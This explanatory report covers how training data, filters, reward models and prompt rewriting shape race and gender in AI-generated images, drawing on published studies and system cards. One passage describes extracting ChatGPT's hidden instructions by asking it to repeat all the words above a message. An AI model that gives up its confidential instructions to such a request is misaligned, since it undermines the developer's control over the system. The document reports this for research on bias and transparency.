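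An earlier study shows that a model can seem to exaggerate its data or not, depending on which training pictures researchers use for comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 on 62 occupations. They used four prompts for each occupation, generated 500 pictures per prompt, and compared them with training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupation. They calculated amplification as

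A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. Each term is a distance from an even split, so A is positive when the generated pictures are more skewed than the training pictures.

For engineers, 10% of the generated pictures and 25% of the training pictures showed women. These shares are 40 and 25 percentage points below an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. But many of the training captions include words such as "female" or "woman", whereas a prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" does not.

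Of the training pictures of engineers whose captions included gender words, 40% showed women. Of those whose captions had no gender words, only 10% did, the same share as in the generated pictures. The generated pictures and this second group are both 40 percentage points from an even split, so the amplification between them is 40 − 40 = 0. The model reproduced the imbalance in the training pictures whose captions didn't mention gender.

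The gap arises because people tend to mention gender when it surprises them. Captions included a gender word for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Luo and colleagues call such habits "human reporting bias" and think they help explain the associations they found in their own audit.

Captions and prompts also differ in other ways. The word "president" in a caption could refer to the head of a company or a club, but the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" usually produced what looked like a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the 500 captions for each occupation whose wording was closest to the prompt. The average amplification fell with each improvement:

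| Training captions used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points | 7.97 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points | 6.01 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 points | 3.59 points |

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, about two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. The rest varied with the prompt. It was 1.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when the occupation followed "A photo of the face of", and 8.72 points when it followed "A portrait photo of".

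Seshadri and colleagues also removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions themselves as prompts. Average amplification was then only 0.68 points, partly because some captions specify a gender, and the model's images matched it 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Stable Diffusion therefore came close to reproducing the mix in its data when prompted with the sort of text it was trained on.

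The method probably makes the model look more faithful to its training data than it is, because Seshadri and colleagues excluded occupations in which women were the majority in one set of pictures and the minority in the other. Girrbach and colleagues found that such reversals were common for words associated with women. The formula could not have measured these reversals well anyway. If women made up 60% of the training pictures and 40% of the generated ones, both would be 10 points from an even split, and the amplification would be zero.

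Whether the model amplified the data or copied part of it matters a great deal to someone trying to fix the problem, even though a user who types "an engineer" gets a man in nine out of ten pictures either way. Adding photographs captioned "female engineer" would increase the share of women in the data, but it might do little for a prompt that says only "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest that people who assemble training data should consider how users write prompts, and perhaps rewrite captions to match. A developer who knows about the mismatch between captions and prompts and leaves it in place has arguably made a choice.

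### The dispute over whether bias is "a data problem"

A well-known argument about bias in training data predates Stable Diffusion. PULSE, a research program from 2020, turned blurry photographs of faces into sharp ones by searching for a realistic face that would look like the blurry photograph when shrunk to the same size. Many different faces can fit the same few pixels, so the program had to fill in the missing detail. In June 2020, a Twitter user gave it a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man.

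The online magazine The Gradient collected the exchange that followed. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He attributed PULSE's bias to its network having learned mainly from pictures of white people, and said the same system would make everyone look African if its developers trained it on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

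LeCun replied that a model's architecture, its training objective and the way people deploy it could also cause bias. But he maintained that data was clearly the cause in PULSE's case and had become the main cause in general. Engineers designed the features of older systems by hand and could introduce their own assumptions. Newer systems learn their features from raw pictures, so he thought most of the remaining bias had to come from the data.

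Several researchers disputed this step. Maxim Raginsky argued that what a system learns depends on how data, architecture, training method and objective interact, and that researchers should not ignore this when discussing bias. When LeCun suggested showing the system an equal number of examples from each category during training, Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that this was also a choice about the algorithm.

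El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that even if a system learned from the entire American population, the faces it produced could depend on how its developers chose to measure error. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a program must give one answer for five people whose skin tones are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 on a ten-point scale. The answer that minimises squared error is the average, 3. Minimising absolute error instead gives the middle value, 2, which the fifth person's skin tone does not affect. El Mhamdi suspected that absolute error would produce more Black faces, whereas in this example it favours the majority. But the example supports his general point that the same data can lead to different results.

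LeCun's own description also suggests that data was not the whole explanation. He wrote that the training set contained mainly white people and that the system made everyone look white. If "everyone" is even roughly right, the data explains why the system favored white faces, but something in the method must explain why it produced them almost every time.

Part of the disagreement was about blame rather than causes. In the philosophical essay *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) separates the location of a bias from responsibility for it, since we can find a bias in the dataset without knowing whether the people who collected the data were careless.

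Stinson also gives an example in which correcting the data would make no sense. School boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, but were slow to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list was accurate, and the only way to change it would have been to change people's surnames. The harm came from using alphabetical order to decide who got a teacher first.

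Deborah Raji, who researches accountability in AI, responded to PULSE by telling The Verge that "the negligence of not testing for this situation is astounding", according to the incident's report in the AI Incident Database. She attributed the problem to an oversight in testing, which is compatible with LeCun's view of the data because where a bias is located is a separate question from who is responsible for it. LeCun thought that such a bias was much more serious in a product than in an academic paper.

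Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that people who believe a model only reflects its data will try to remove bias only by changing the data. This is expensive, and it works only if developers know in advance which characteristics will cause problems and have complete labels for those characteristics and for anything that could stand in for them. Changing the model's design may be less of a burden.

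Some evidence for this view comes from experiments that keep the training data the same. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, a 2020 study of models trained on celebrity photographs, compared groups of 30 models with and without compression, which makes a model smaller and reduces the computing power it needs. The study then looked for photographs that the two groups usually labelled differently. Since both groups had learned from the same photographs, these differences point to compression as the cause.

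The second condition is hard to meet for image generators. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, could not assign a race to more than half of the people in the LAION-400M dataset. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later article on AI ethics, endorses Hooker's argument and adds that a system may infer a person's group from other details even when the labels are complete.

However, Hooker's argument does not show that data is unimportant. The expense of repairing data is a reason to look for alternatives, but it is not evidence of what caused the problem. To find the cause, researchers have to change the data and see what happens.

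### Experiments that change the data

LeCun's prediction about Senegal describes an experiment of this kind, in which only the data changes. Girrbach and colleagues cite a study by Al Sahili and colleagues that comes close to it for CLIP, comparing models of the same size trained on different collections of 400 million captioned pictures. The model trained on LAION-400M showed more gender bias, and the one trained on OpenAI's private collection showed more racial bias. Expanding the LAION dataset to 2 billion pictures doubled the gender skew, so collecting more data from the same kind of source did not help.

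This supports LeCun's view that data matters a great deal. But Girrbach and colleagues also describe a comparison by Birhane and colleagues that supports Raginsky's view that data and architecture interact. With the same increase in data, some large models became 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals and 69% more likely to label Latino men as criminals, while some smaller models became less likely to do so.

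In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) directly controlled the mix of training data for image generators. They trained small diffusion models to draw handwritten sixes and nines, using training sets in which sixes made up from 60% to 90% of the digits. For each mix, they built models of five depths. A deeper model passes the picture through more stages and represents it more abstractly.

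The shallowest models roughly reproduced the mix in their data, while deeper ones drew the rarer digit less often than it appeared in training. A shallow model with about as many adjustable values as the deepest one behaved like the small shallow model, so the number of adjustable values did not explain the difference. The researchers found the same pattern with celebrity photographs. Women appeared in 58% of the training pictures and in about 71% of the pictures generated by the model with the largest skew.

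Hakemi and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to a program that uses the training examples most similar to the picture it is making. A more abstract model in effect uses more examples at once, which favours the majority. Suppose each picture shows whichever gender is in the majority among a few examples, chosen at random from a set in which 60% show women. With one example, 60% of the pictures will show women. With three, 65% will, and with nine, 73%. If the set is evenly split, half the pictures will show women however many examples are used. This simplifies how a diffusion model works, but it shows how a design with no preference for either group can enlarge an imbalance in the data.

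On this account, both sides of the 2020 dispute were partly right. The data determined which group gained, and the depth of the model determined how much. If the training data had contained equal numbers of each group, the deeper models would have had no imbalance to exaggerate. However, these models did not take written prompts, so the experiment did not test for skews that enter through language.

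*Bias Begets Bias* (2024) tested that possibility. It describes a small diffusion model trained from scratch on 36,000 artificial pictures, with equal numbers of men and women among both the nurses and the philosophers. All the people were white and had black hair, so that gender would be the main difference between them. But the text embeddings still contained gender bias. The model drew more women than men as nurses and more men than women as philosophers.

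The pictures were only 64 pixels wide, and some did not contain a person at all, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how large the effect would be in a commercial product. "The training data" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the pictures, which were balanced here, or the separate data that a text encoder learns from. A developer who balances the photographs but uses someone else's encoder may bring back a skew from a dataset that nobody on the team has seen.

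Training data can introduce a bias without determining its size. Roos and colleagues kept trained models unchanged and varied only the settings that control how the models turn noise into a picture, such as the number of steps and the amount of randomness added. They tested Stable Diffusion and small models trained on deliberately biased sets of digits and faces. Developers usually choose these settings for speed and picture quality, but some choices increased the bias and others reduced it.

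## Experiments on design choices that were not about race or gender

Developers make many choices, like the settings that Roos and colleagues varied, without meaning to change who appears in the pictures. They remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data, discard pictures that look low-quality, and tune the finished model to produce pictures people like. Researchers can test whether such a choice changes who appears by building two versions of a system that differ only in that choice and comparing the people in their pictures. Outside auditors of a commercial product can rarely do this, because they have only the version the developer released.

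### A safety filter that removed women

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in 2022, while preparing DALL·E 2. Its classifiers for violent and sexual pictures also removed many harmless ones. OpenAI accepted this because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget what it has learned.

To check that the filters worked, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered dataset. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but for some prompts it also drew fewer women, which OpenAI called an unexpected side effect. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, which OpenAI attributed mostly to the training data, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

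OpenAI suspected two causes. Even if the dataset contained as many women as men, it might show women in sexualised contexts more often, so a perfectly accurate filter would still remove more pictures of women. The classifiers might also be biased, for example by flagging harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. The experiment could not separate the effect of the web's pictures from that of OpenAI's own classifiers.

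The filters examined only the pictures, so OpenAI could use the captions to measure what the filters had removed. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If each word had appeared 1,000 times before filtering, "woman" would appear 860 times afterwards and "man" 940 times, so "woman" would fall from 50% to about 48% of the combined total.

That shift alone seems too small to explain why the model came to show nearly every chief executive as a man. The filters may have removed a larger share of the pictures that influence the output for this prompt, or the model may have amplified a small change in its data, as the deeper models of Hakemi and colleagues did. OpenAI published no counts for the chief executive pictures, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. Two training runs can also differ by chance, but this does not affect the caption counts, which describe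 the data.

### Keeping the filter and correcting its side effect

OpenAI kept the filters and changed how much each remaining picture counted in training. In its cats-and-dogs example, described earlier, filtering turns an even split into two thirds cats and one third dogs. Counting every remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

Real datasets have no short list of categories to rebalance, so OpenAI calculated a weight for each picture. It drew pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each one came from, treating the two as equally likely at the start. The weight was

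w = P(unfiltered|image) / P(filtered|image)

where the top is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the picture came from the unfiltered dataset, and the bottom is the same for the filtered one. If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

The formula gives the same answer for the cats and dogs as counting each dog twice. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered pictures and 1/3 of the filtered ones, so a dog picture has a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 of coming from the unfiltered dataset, and its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives each cat picture a weight of 0.75, half that of a dog picture.

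The method does not work if the classifier is too accurate. A perfect classifier would learn the filters' exact rule and give every surviving picture the same weight, which would change nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise broad kinds of picture but could not predict whether the filters would have removed a particular one. Surviving pictures could then be given more weight to make up for similar ones that the filters had removed.

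After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had seen a problem. In the weighted captions, the frequency changes for the two words shrank to about 1% and −1%. Compensating for the filter largely undid the original skew, which is further evidence that filtering caused it. But the method is meant only to restore the unfiltered mix, in which chief executives were already mostly men. OpenAI treated the biases in the original dataset as a separate and harder problem.

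### Filters can push in different directions

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that a filter for adult content "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. The model became better at buildings and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. In response to users, the company made the filter less aggressive and trained the model further. It gave no figures for women and men.

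Developers also filter for quality. One common method uses the CLIP model to score how well each caption matches its picture, then discards pairs below a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited this method on CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned pictures, where the standard threshold keeps the best-matching 30%. The filter was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce, and the filter made them scarcer, an effect Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification".

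The developers set these thresholds to improve results on tests such as recognising objects in photographs. They used the same method to assemble LAION-400M and LAION-5B, the datasets behind much of the evidence on training data. Part of any skew that researchers trace to those datasets may therefore come from the filter rather than the web. Hong and colleagues examined only the data, so their audit does not show how much the exclusions changed the pictures a generator later produced.

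*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that a filter for attractive pictures favoured those with captions mentioning women. The filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, estimates how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with it. Among 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5, those with captions mentioning women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, while those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The words "woman" and "women" appeared in 15,706 captions above the threshold, and "gay" and "gays" appeared in 102.

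Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the program's history from code, documentation and a video to find out how this preference arose. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION, built the program alone. He chose its design by looking at the results, and gave three sets of ratings equal weight because that suited what he called his "subjective taste". About 60% of the rated pictures came from an English-language photography competition site, and most of the rest were generated pictures that AI enthusiasts had rated.

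Taylor and colleagues connect the preference for women to a long tradition of Western art made for male viewers. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second predictor on other people's ratings. The program scores portraits highly, and captions of portraits may mention women more often than other captions do, which could also explain the preference. Under either explanation, the stated aim was to produce attractive pictures, and pursuing it changed who appeared in them.

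### When a better score means a different person

Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise a reward score. They first generated reference pictures, three for each combination of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations, using prompts that named the group, such as "an Asian female doctor". They then searched for starting noise that would lead a generator to produce a similar person when the prompt was only "a doctor".

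From that noise, they made 100 small adjustments, each of the form

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K + λR]

R is the reward model's score for the resulting picture, and λ sets how much that score counts. K keeps the noise within a normal range. The gradient is the direction in which the quantity in brackets rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. The generator and the prompt stayed the same throughout, so a reward model that measured only quality should not have changed the person's race or gender.

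With ImageReward or HPS, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people were classified as White after the adjustments. The average across all the non-White groups was 76% with ImageReward and 89% with HPS, while people who started as White overwhelmingly stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men. When the researchers made λ negative, so that each step lowered the score, Black, Latino and Asian people were more likely to keep their original classification. The result therefore depended on whether the adjustments raised or lowered the score, which makes it hard to blame adjustments in general.

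Abdel Magid and colleagues gave the reward models sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward usually ranked White people highest, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to score men higher in jobs that mostly employ men and women higher in jobs that mostly employ women. A picture can therefore score higher if it shows a more typical person for the job.

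In a separate test, the prompts named the person's gender and an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza. Optimising for PickScore also had the side effect of raising the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The researchers counted anything above the lowest of the classifier's four levels, so the flagged pictures include mild cases.

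Optimising a single picture heavily for a higher score does not show what happens in a given product, where a developer may apply the reward less strongly, combine it with other aims or not use it at all. CLIP also assigned the racial labels, and HPS is a modified version of CLIP, so some of the adjustments could have changed CLIP's classification more than they changed what a person would see. The published examples do show visible changes, however.

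### Preferences for faces, and their effect on gender

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* traces such effects back to the people who rate pictures. In the experiment, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces that they believed were all AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs in each set, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. They did so even when asked about image quality, though the effect was weaker than when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

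The researchers found the reward models' bias towards attractive faces, mentioned earlier, by editing 40 features of faces one at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five models trained on human preferences. The edits may have changed other features too, but the researchers found a similar, weaker correlation in real photographs scored by HPSv3, one of the four.

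The effect was strong enough to override the prompt. Given "a photo of an unattractive face", one generator produced faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by a program trained on human ratings. After 20 steps of optimisation for HPSv2.1, the same prompt produced an average of 0.87. In another test on 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. Most faces whose apparent age changed looked younger.

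Those results again come from adjusting individual pictures, but the researchers also tuned a model that generates faces with PickScore and produced 1,000 pictures from the same random starting points before and after. The tuned model's faces were younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White. Tuning a model is closer to what developers do. The researchers found that 10 of the 18 openly available image models on a popular leaderboard in August 2026 had undergone some form of preference tuning and 3 had not. The documentation for the other 5 was unclear.

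A preference for attractive faces does not push every system towards women. In experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues, ImageReward turned many images of women into images of men, whereas HPSv2.1 mostly did the opposite in the experiment described here. The two experiments used different prompts, so they do not directly compare the reward models.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* contains a more direct comparison, using a model that generates video. The researchers started from one base model and tuned separate copies with different reward models. They then requested videos of people doing 42 activities, with prompts that named an ethnicity but no gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". Three AI models labelled the people in the videos. The gender score was

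(men − women) / (men + women)

so 1 means only men, −1 means only women and 0 means an even split. A score of 0.80 corresponds to 90% men.

| Version of the video model | Gender score | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.80 | 90% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 0.91 | 96% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 0.37 | 69% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tuned with a reward model built to prefer men | 0.96 | 98% |
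| Tuned with a reward model built to prefer women | 0.31 | 65% |

The copies started from the same base model, so its original training data cannot explain why one showed 96% men and another 61%. The difference between HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 is especially striking because they are versions of the same reward model, trained on different sets of human choices.

The researchers found some signs of the same pattern in those choices. In the dataset behind HPSv2.0, raters who chose between a man and a woman doing the same thing preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities. In the dataset behind PickScore, raters preferred the woman for 11 of 18, which is close to chance. The data for HPSv2.1 is not public.

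For the last two rows of the table, the researchers deliberately built in a gender preference. They assembled 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each matching a picture of a man with one of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The man's picture won every pair in one version of the dataset and lost every pair in the other. Because only the winners differed, the results are strong evidence that preferences in the ratings can pass through a reward model and change who appears in generated pictures.

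### A deliberate choice and an unintended result

The table also shows why pictures alone are poor evidence of intent. Tuning with HPSv2.1, a general preference score, reduced the share of men to 61% as a side effect. Tuning with a reward model built specifically to favour women reduced it only to 65%. An auditor who saw only the videos might easily guess wrong about which developer had set out to show more women.

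OpenAI deliberately filtered sexual pictures out of its data, and this made the skew worse, which supports the view that a design choice caused the added skew. But OpenAI did not filter the data so that its model would draw fewer female chief executives, and it worked to reverse the effect after finding it.

A side effect is easier to foresee once somebody has measured and published it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and relied more on narrow ones, such as those for graphic sexualisation. It did this partly to get more training data and partly to reduce the bias against generating women, which the card attributes to the same two causes that OpenAI had suspected in 2022. By then, the company was considering the effect on gender when it chose its filters.

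Other developers could read the same findings, so a company that now adds a similar filter cannot plausibly call such an effect unforeseeable. It can expect that the mix of people may change, but it usually has to measure the change to learn its direction. OpenAI's safety filter removed more women than men, the aesthetic filter favoured pictures of women, and two versions of one reward model moved the share of men in opposite directions.

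Training a second model for comparison is expensive, but some of these measurements are quick. OpenAI's count of caption words across hundreds of millions of pictures took only a few minutes on its computing cluster. A developer who tunes a model with someone else's reward model may be unable to inspect the ratings behind it, as with HPSv2.1, but can still count who appears in the model's pictures before and after tuning. If the developer skips that count, the oversight explanation also applies. If the developer makes the count and releases the model unchanged, it has knowingly accepted the side effect, and philosophers disagree about how close that comes to intending it.

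## Steps added to change who appears

The filters and reward models in those experiments served another purpose but also changed the mix of people in the images. Developers have also added steps whose stated purpose was to change that mix. The best evidence for these demographic interventions comes from the developers' announcements and the reports they publish with new models, usually called system cards or model cards.

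In July 2022, OpenAI announced a new technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI introduced it in response to biased pictures that early users had flagged, and said it was still researching how the model might reflect biases in its training data.

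OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after it applied the technique. It did not give the two percentages, so the rise could have been from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%. The figure also measures whether users noticed diversity, not whether the pictures matched the world's population.

The announcement said only that the technique worked "at the system level", which suggests a step added around the image model. Some users soon noticed it. *ChatGPT image bias*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), cites a forum post from the same month by someone making storyboards who found that a character's ethnicity changed between pictures.

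### How prompt rewriting works

OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3. According to its 2023 system card, most people pictured in an early trial looked white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to describe more diverse people. The company wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to show more varied groups of people when the user had not specified who was in them, which is unusually direct evidence of deliberate design.

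A system that rewrites prompts in this way first detects whether the request involves people. OpenAI's early versions sometimes got this wrong. One added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene about a kingdom of tiny potato kings.

The system then checks whether the user has already named a group. A prompt may specify one person's race but not another's, which can complicate this check. OpenAI tested a scene in which a woman played the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too. Calling him African did not affect her appearance in the same way. If the system describes only some of the people, the image model's associations shape how the others look.

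If the prompt doesn't name a group, the system chooses descriptors, such as "a South Asian woman". The developer can supply a list and set the odds of each descriptor, or let the language model pick. Either choice sets a baseline for who appears, even if nobody has discussed which baseline is right.

Finally, the system passes the new prompt to the image model, which responds to all of it. OpenAI compared two prompts for a picture of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park. Adding the word "Japanese" changed the man's appearance, as intended, but also changed the park.

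OpenAI scored six versions of this process on how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. ChatGPT scored 60.8 before tuning and 64.0 after. Adding a second language model to revise the tuned version's prompts raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and the user's experience. Any remaining faults were therefore partly the result of a trade-off, because OpenAI had tested a version that followed its guidelines better. However, the scores combine several tasks and do not show how often the system wrongly changed a historical prompt.

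### What an even draw does to a historical prompt

The same rule can work well for some prompts and badly for others. Suppose that, without added rules, a generator shows 90% of firefighters as members of group A. Its developer adds a rule that splits people evenly among four groups whenever the prompt doesn't name one. Group A's share falls to 25%, and the firefighters are now as varied as the developer wanted.

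Then a user asks for a soldier from an army whose members all belonged to group A. The rule works as it did for the firefighter, so three in four pictures are wrong. If a picture shows four soldiers and the rule chooses separately for each, all four will belong to group A in only one picture out of 256.

The developer now adds a context check that exempts prompts where history fixes the group, and it catches 95% of them. Out of 1,000 such prompts, 50 still get the even draw, and about 38 of those produce the wrong soldier. The error rate is

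0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375

or 3.75%, down from 75%. For pictures of four soldiers, it falls from more than 99% to about 5%.

Even a low error rate can produce many errors in a popular service. Suppose a service makes a billion pictures a week, and one in 10,000 comes from a prompt of this kind. With an error rate of 3.75%, it would produce 3,750 wrong pictures every week. The rule would look absurd if users shared even a few of them.

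The developer could make the check more cautious. Suppose it then exempts 99% of the historical prompts, but also mistakenly exempts a fifth of the requests for firefighters. The error rate for single soldiers drops to 0.75%, and group A's share of the firefighters rises from 25% to 38%. That may well be worthwhile, because a missed exemption can make a particular picture false, while a needless one only shifts the mix across many pictures.

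### The instructions ChatGPT repeated

ChatGPT produced a more detailed version of OpenAI's rules. *How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (Conitzer and Leben, 2024) describes how Leben asked the chatbot in December 2023 to repeat all the words above his message. It replied with what looked like its hidden instructions, which were to specify the descent and gender of each person and to use all descents with "EQUAL probability".

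The instructions gave six examples of descents: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing, so an even draw from this list would make a third of the people white, a sixth Black and none East Asian. ChatGPT may have added other descents, since these were only examples, but the results of an "equal" rule still depend on the categories used. The instructions also called for choices "grounded in reality", which is hard to reconcile with equal odds for every occupation.

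Conitzer and Leben use pictures of American doctors to show how the choice of rule changes who appears. Giving the five racial groups in the US census equal odds would make 20% of the doctors Black. Matching the US population would make it 14%, and matching the profession would make it 6%. With no intervention, the share might be even lower if the training pictures underrepresent Black doctors. OpenAI's stated aim in 2022 was closest to matching the population, though the world's rather than that of the US, while the 2023 instructions were closest to equal odds.

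A chatbot's account of its own instructions is usually weak evidence. Language models are good at producing plausible text, so a chatbot asked to explain an odd picture may describe a rule that nobody wrote. Leben asked the chatbot to repeat rather than explain, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

In this case, other evidence supports the chatbot's version. Popular AI cites a developer who asked DALL·E 3 in January 2024 for a child called Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, which are five of the six labels in the instructions. Hammad and Sowah found that "A Doctor" became a medical professional who was "South Asian in descent and a woman by gender", an unusual phrase that matches the instruction to specify descent and gender. The instructions also told ChatGPT to adjust only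 descriptions of humans, which was sensible given the earlier results with the potato kings.

A month after Leben obtained the rule, Conitzer found that it had disappeared, with obvious effects on the pictures. He and Leben could not say why OpenAI had removed it. Hammad and Sowah ran their tests after February 2024, so OpenAI's interface for software developers apparently kept a similar rule after ChatGPT had lost it. Even when they added that the prompt was complete and asked for no changes, the doctor became a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

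This difference may largely explain why Hammad and Sowah's audit of DALL·E 3 found mostly women while OpenAI's own test found mostly men. People used the DALL·E 3 image model with different instructions at different times. In its test, OpenAI classified 0% of the individuals as Black, rounded to the nearest percent. If they had been chosen evenly from the list, about 17% would have been Black, so that rule is very unlikely to have been active in the version OpenAI tested.

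The instructions also don't explain all of Hammad and Sowah's results. The part that Conitzer and Leben quote required ChatGPT to state each person's gender but set no ratio of women to men. Choosing evenly would have produced about 50% women, but women made up 65% to 83% of the people shown in the male-dominated professions described earlier, so the language model that wrote the descriptions probably chose women more often. OpenAI had warned in the system card that rewriting could carry its own biases.

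Published or extracted instructions can show that a developer wanted to change who appeared, but they are much weaker evidence that it wanted a particular result. OpenAI plainly tried to diversify pictures of people, but it reported the Filipino man in the potato kingdom as a fault. Showing that a company intended a specific odd picture would take more direct evidence, such as a record of staff approving similar results.

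### The "factuality tax"

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how diversity instructions affect generated images of historical subjects. They assembled 756 test cases, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each case consisted of an event, a type of participant and the groups that took part.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to propose the events and participants. They then retrieved passages from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o use them to determine which groups had been present and which had been the largest. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the answers correct.

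For each case, the researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to show the faces of representative participants. They repeated the request with two added instructions from earlier research, one to show people "from diverse gender / racial groups" and the other stating that anyone could hold the role regardless of gender or skin color. FairFace labelled the faces using two gender and seven racial categories.

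One measure of accuracy was the share of categories that a picture got right, either by showing a group that took part or by leaving out one that did not. This is a lenient measure. If everyone at an event was white and the picture adds one Black participant, it is still right about six of the seven categories and scores 86%. Another measure compared the number of groups in the picture with the number in the historical record:

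(groups in the picture − groups in the record) / number of possible categories

Multiplying the average by the number of categories gives the number of extra groups per picture. The table shows this number for DALL·E 3, averaged over the two instructions.

| Request to DALL·E 3 | Race: categories right | Race: extra groups | Gender: categories right | Gender: extra groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 | 78.4% | 0.10 |
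| Diversity instruction | 56.5% | 2.1 | 70.7% | 0.42 |
| Diversity instruction with facts from Wikipedia | 69.0% | 1.0 | 78.4% | 0.09 |

The instructions lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points for both race and gender. Wan and colleagues summarise the results as a 182% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity and an 11% fall in accuracy. The 182% figure looks more dramatic than the table because it averages a 57% increase for race with a 307% increase for gender, where divergence was very low to begin with.

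Greater diversity did not always reduce accuracy. In the race cases, the instructions made 55% of the results more diverse, and accuracy fell in about two thirds of those. In the rest, accuracy did not measurably fall, perhaps because several racial groups had really been present.

DALL·E 3 also showed too many racial groups when the researchers added no diversity instructions. Some of this excess probably comes from labelling errors. FairFace was right about race 88% of the time in the test described earlier. At that rate, a picture of five people of the same race has a 47% chance of at least one wrong label, which would count as an extra group. OpenAI's own rewriting of prompts could be another cause. Wan and colleagues used OpenAI's developer interface, and Hammad and Sowah found that the system always revised prompts there. If so, the comparison understates the effect of diversity instructions,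 because the baseline already included some.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a cleaner comparison because it is openly available and the researchers ran it themselves. The instructions reduced its racial accuracy by 3 to 5 points and barely changed its gender accuracy. These effects may be small only because the older model was less responsive to the added words.

Wan and colleagues tested several fixes for DALL·E 3. Asking a language model to "think step by step" before writing the prompt restored most of the accuracy for race but almost none for gender. Sometimes the model's reasoning correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, then turned to ways of including women because the diversity instruction still applied. Having the model write down information about the participants fully restored the accuracy for gender, but for race it worked no better than step-by-step reasoning.

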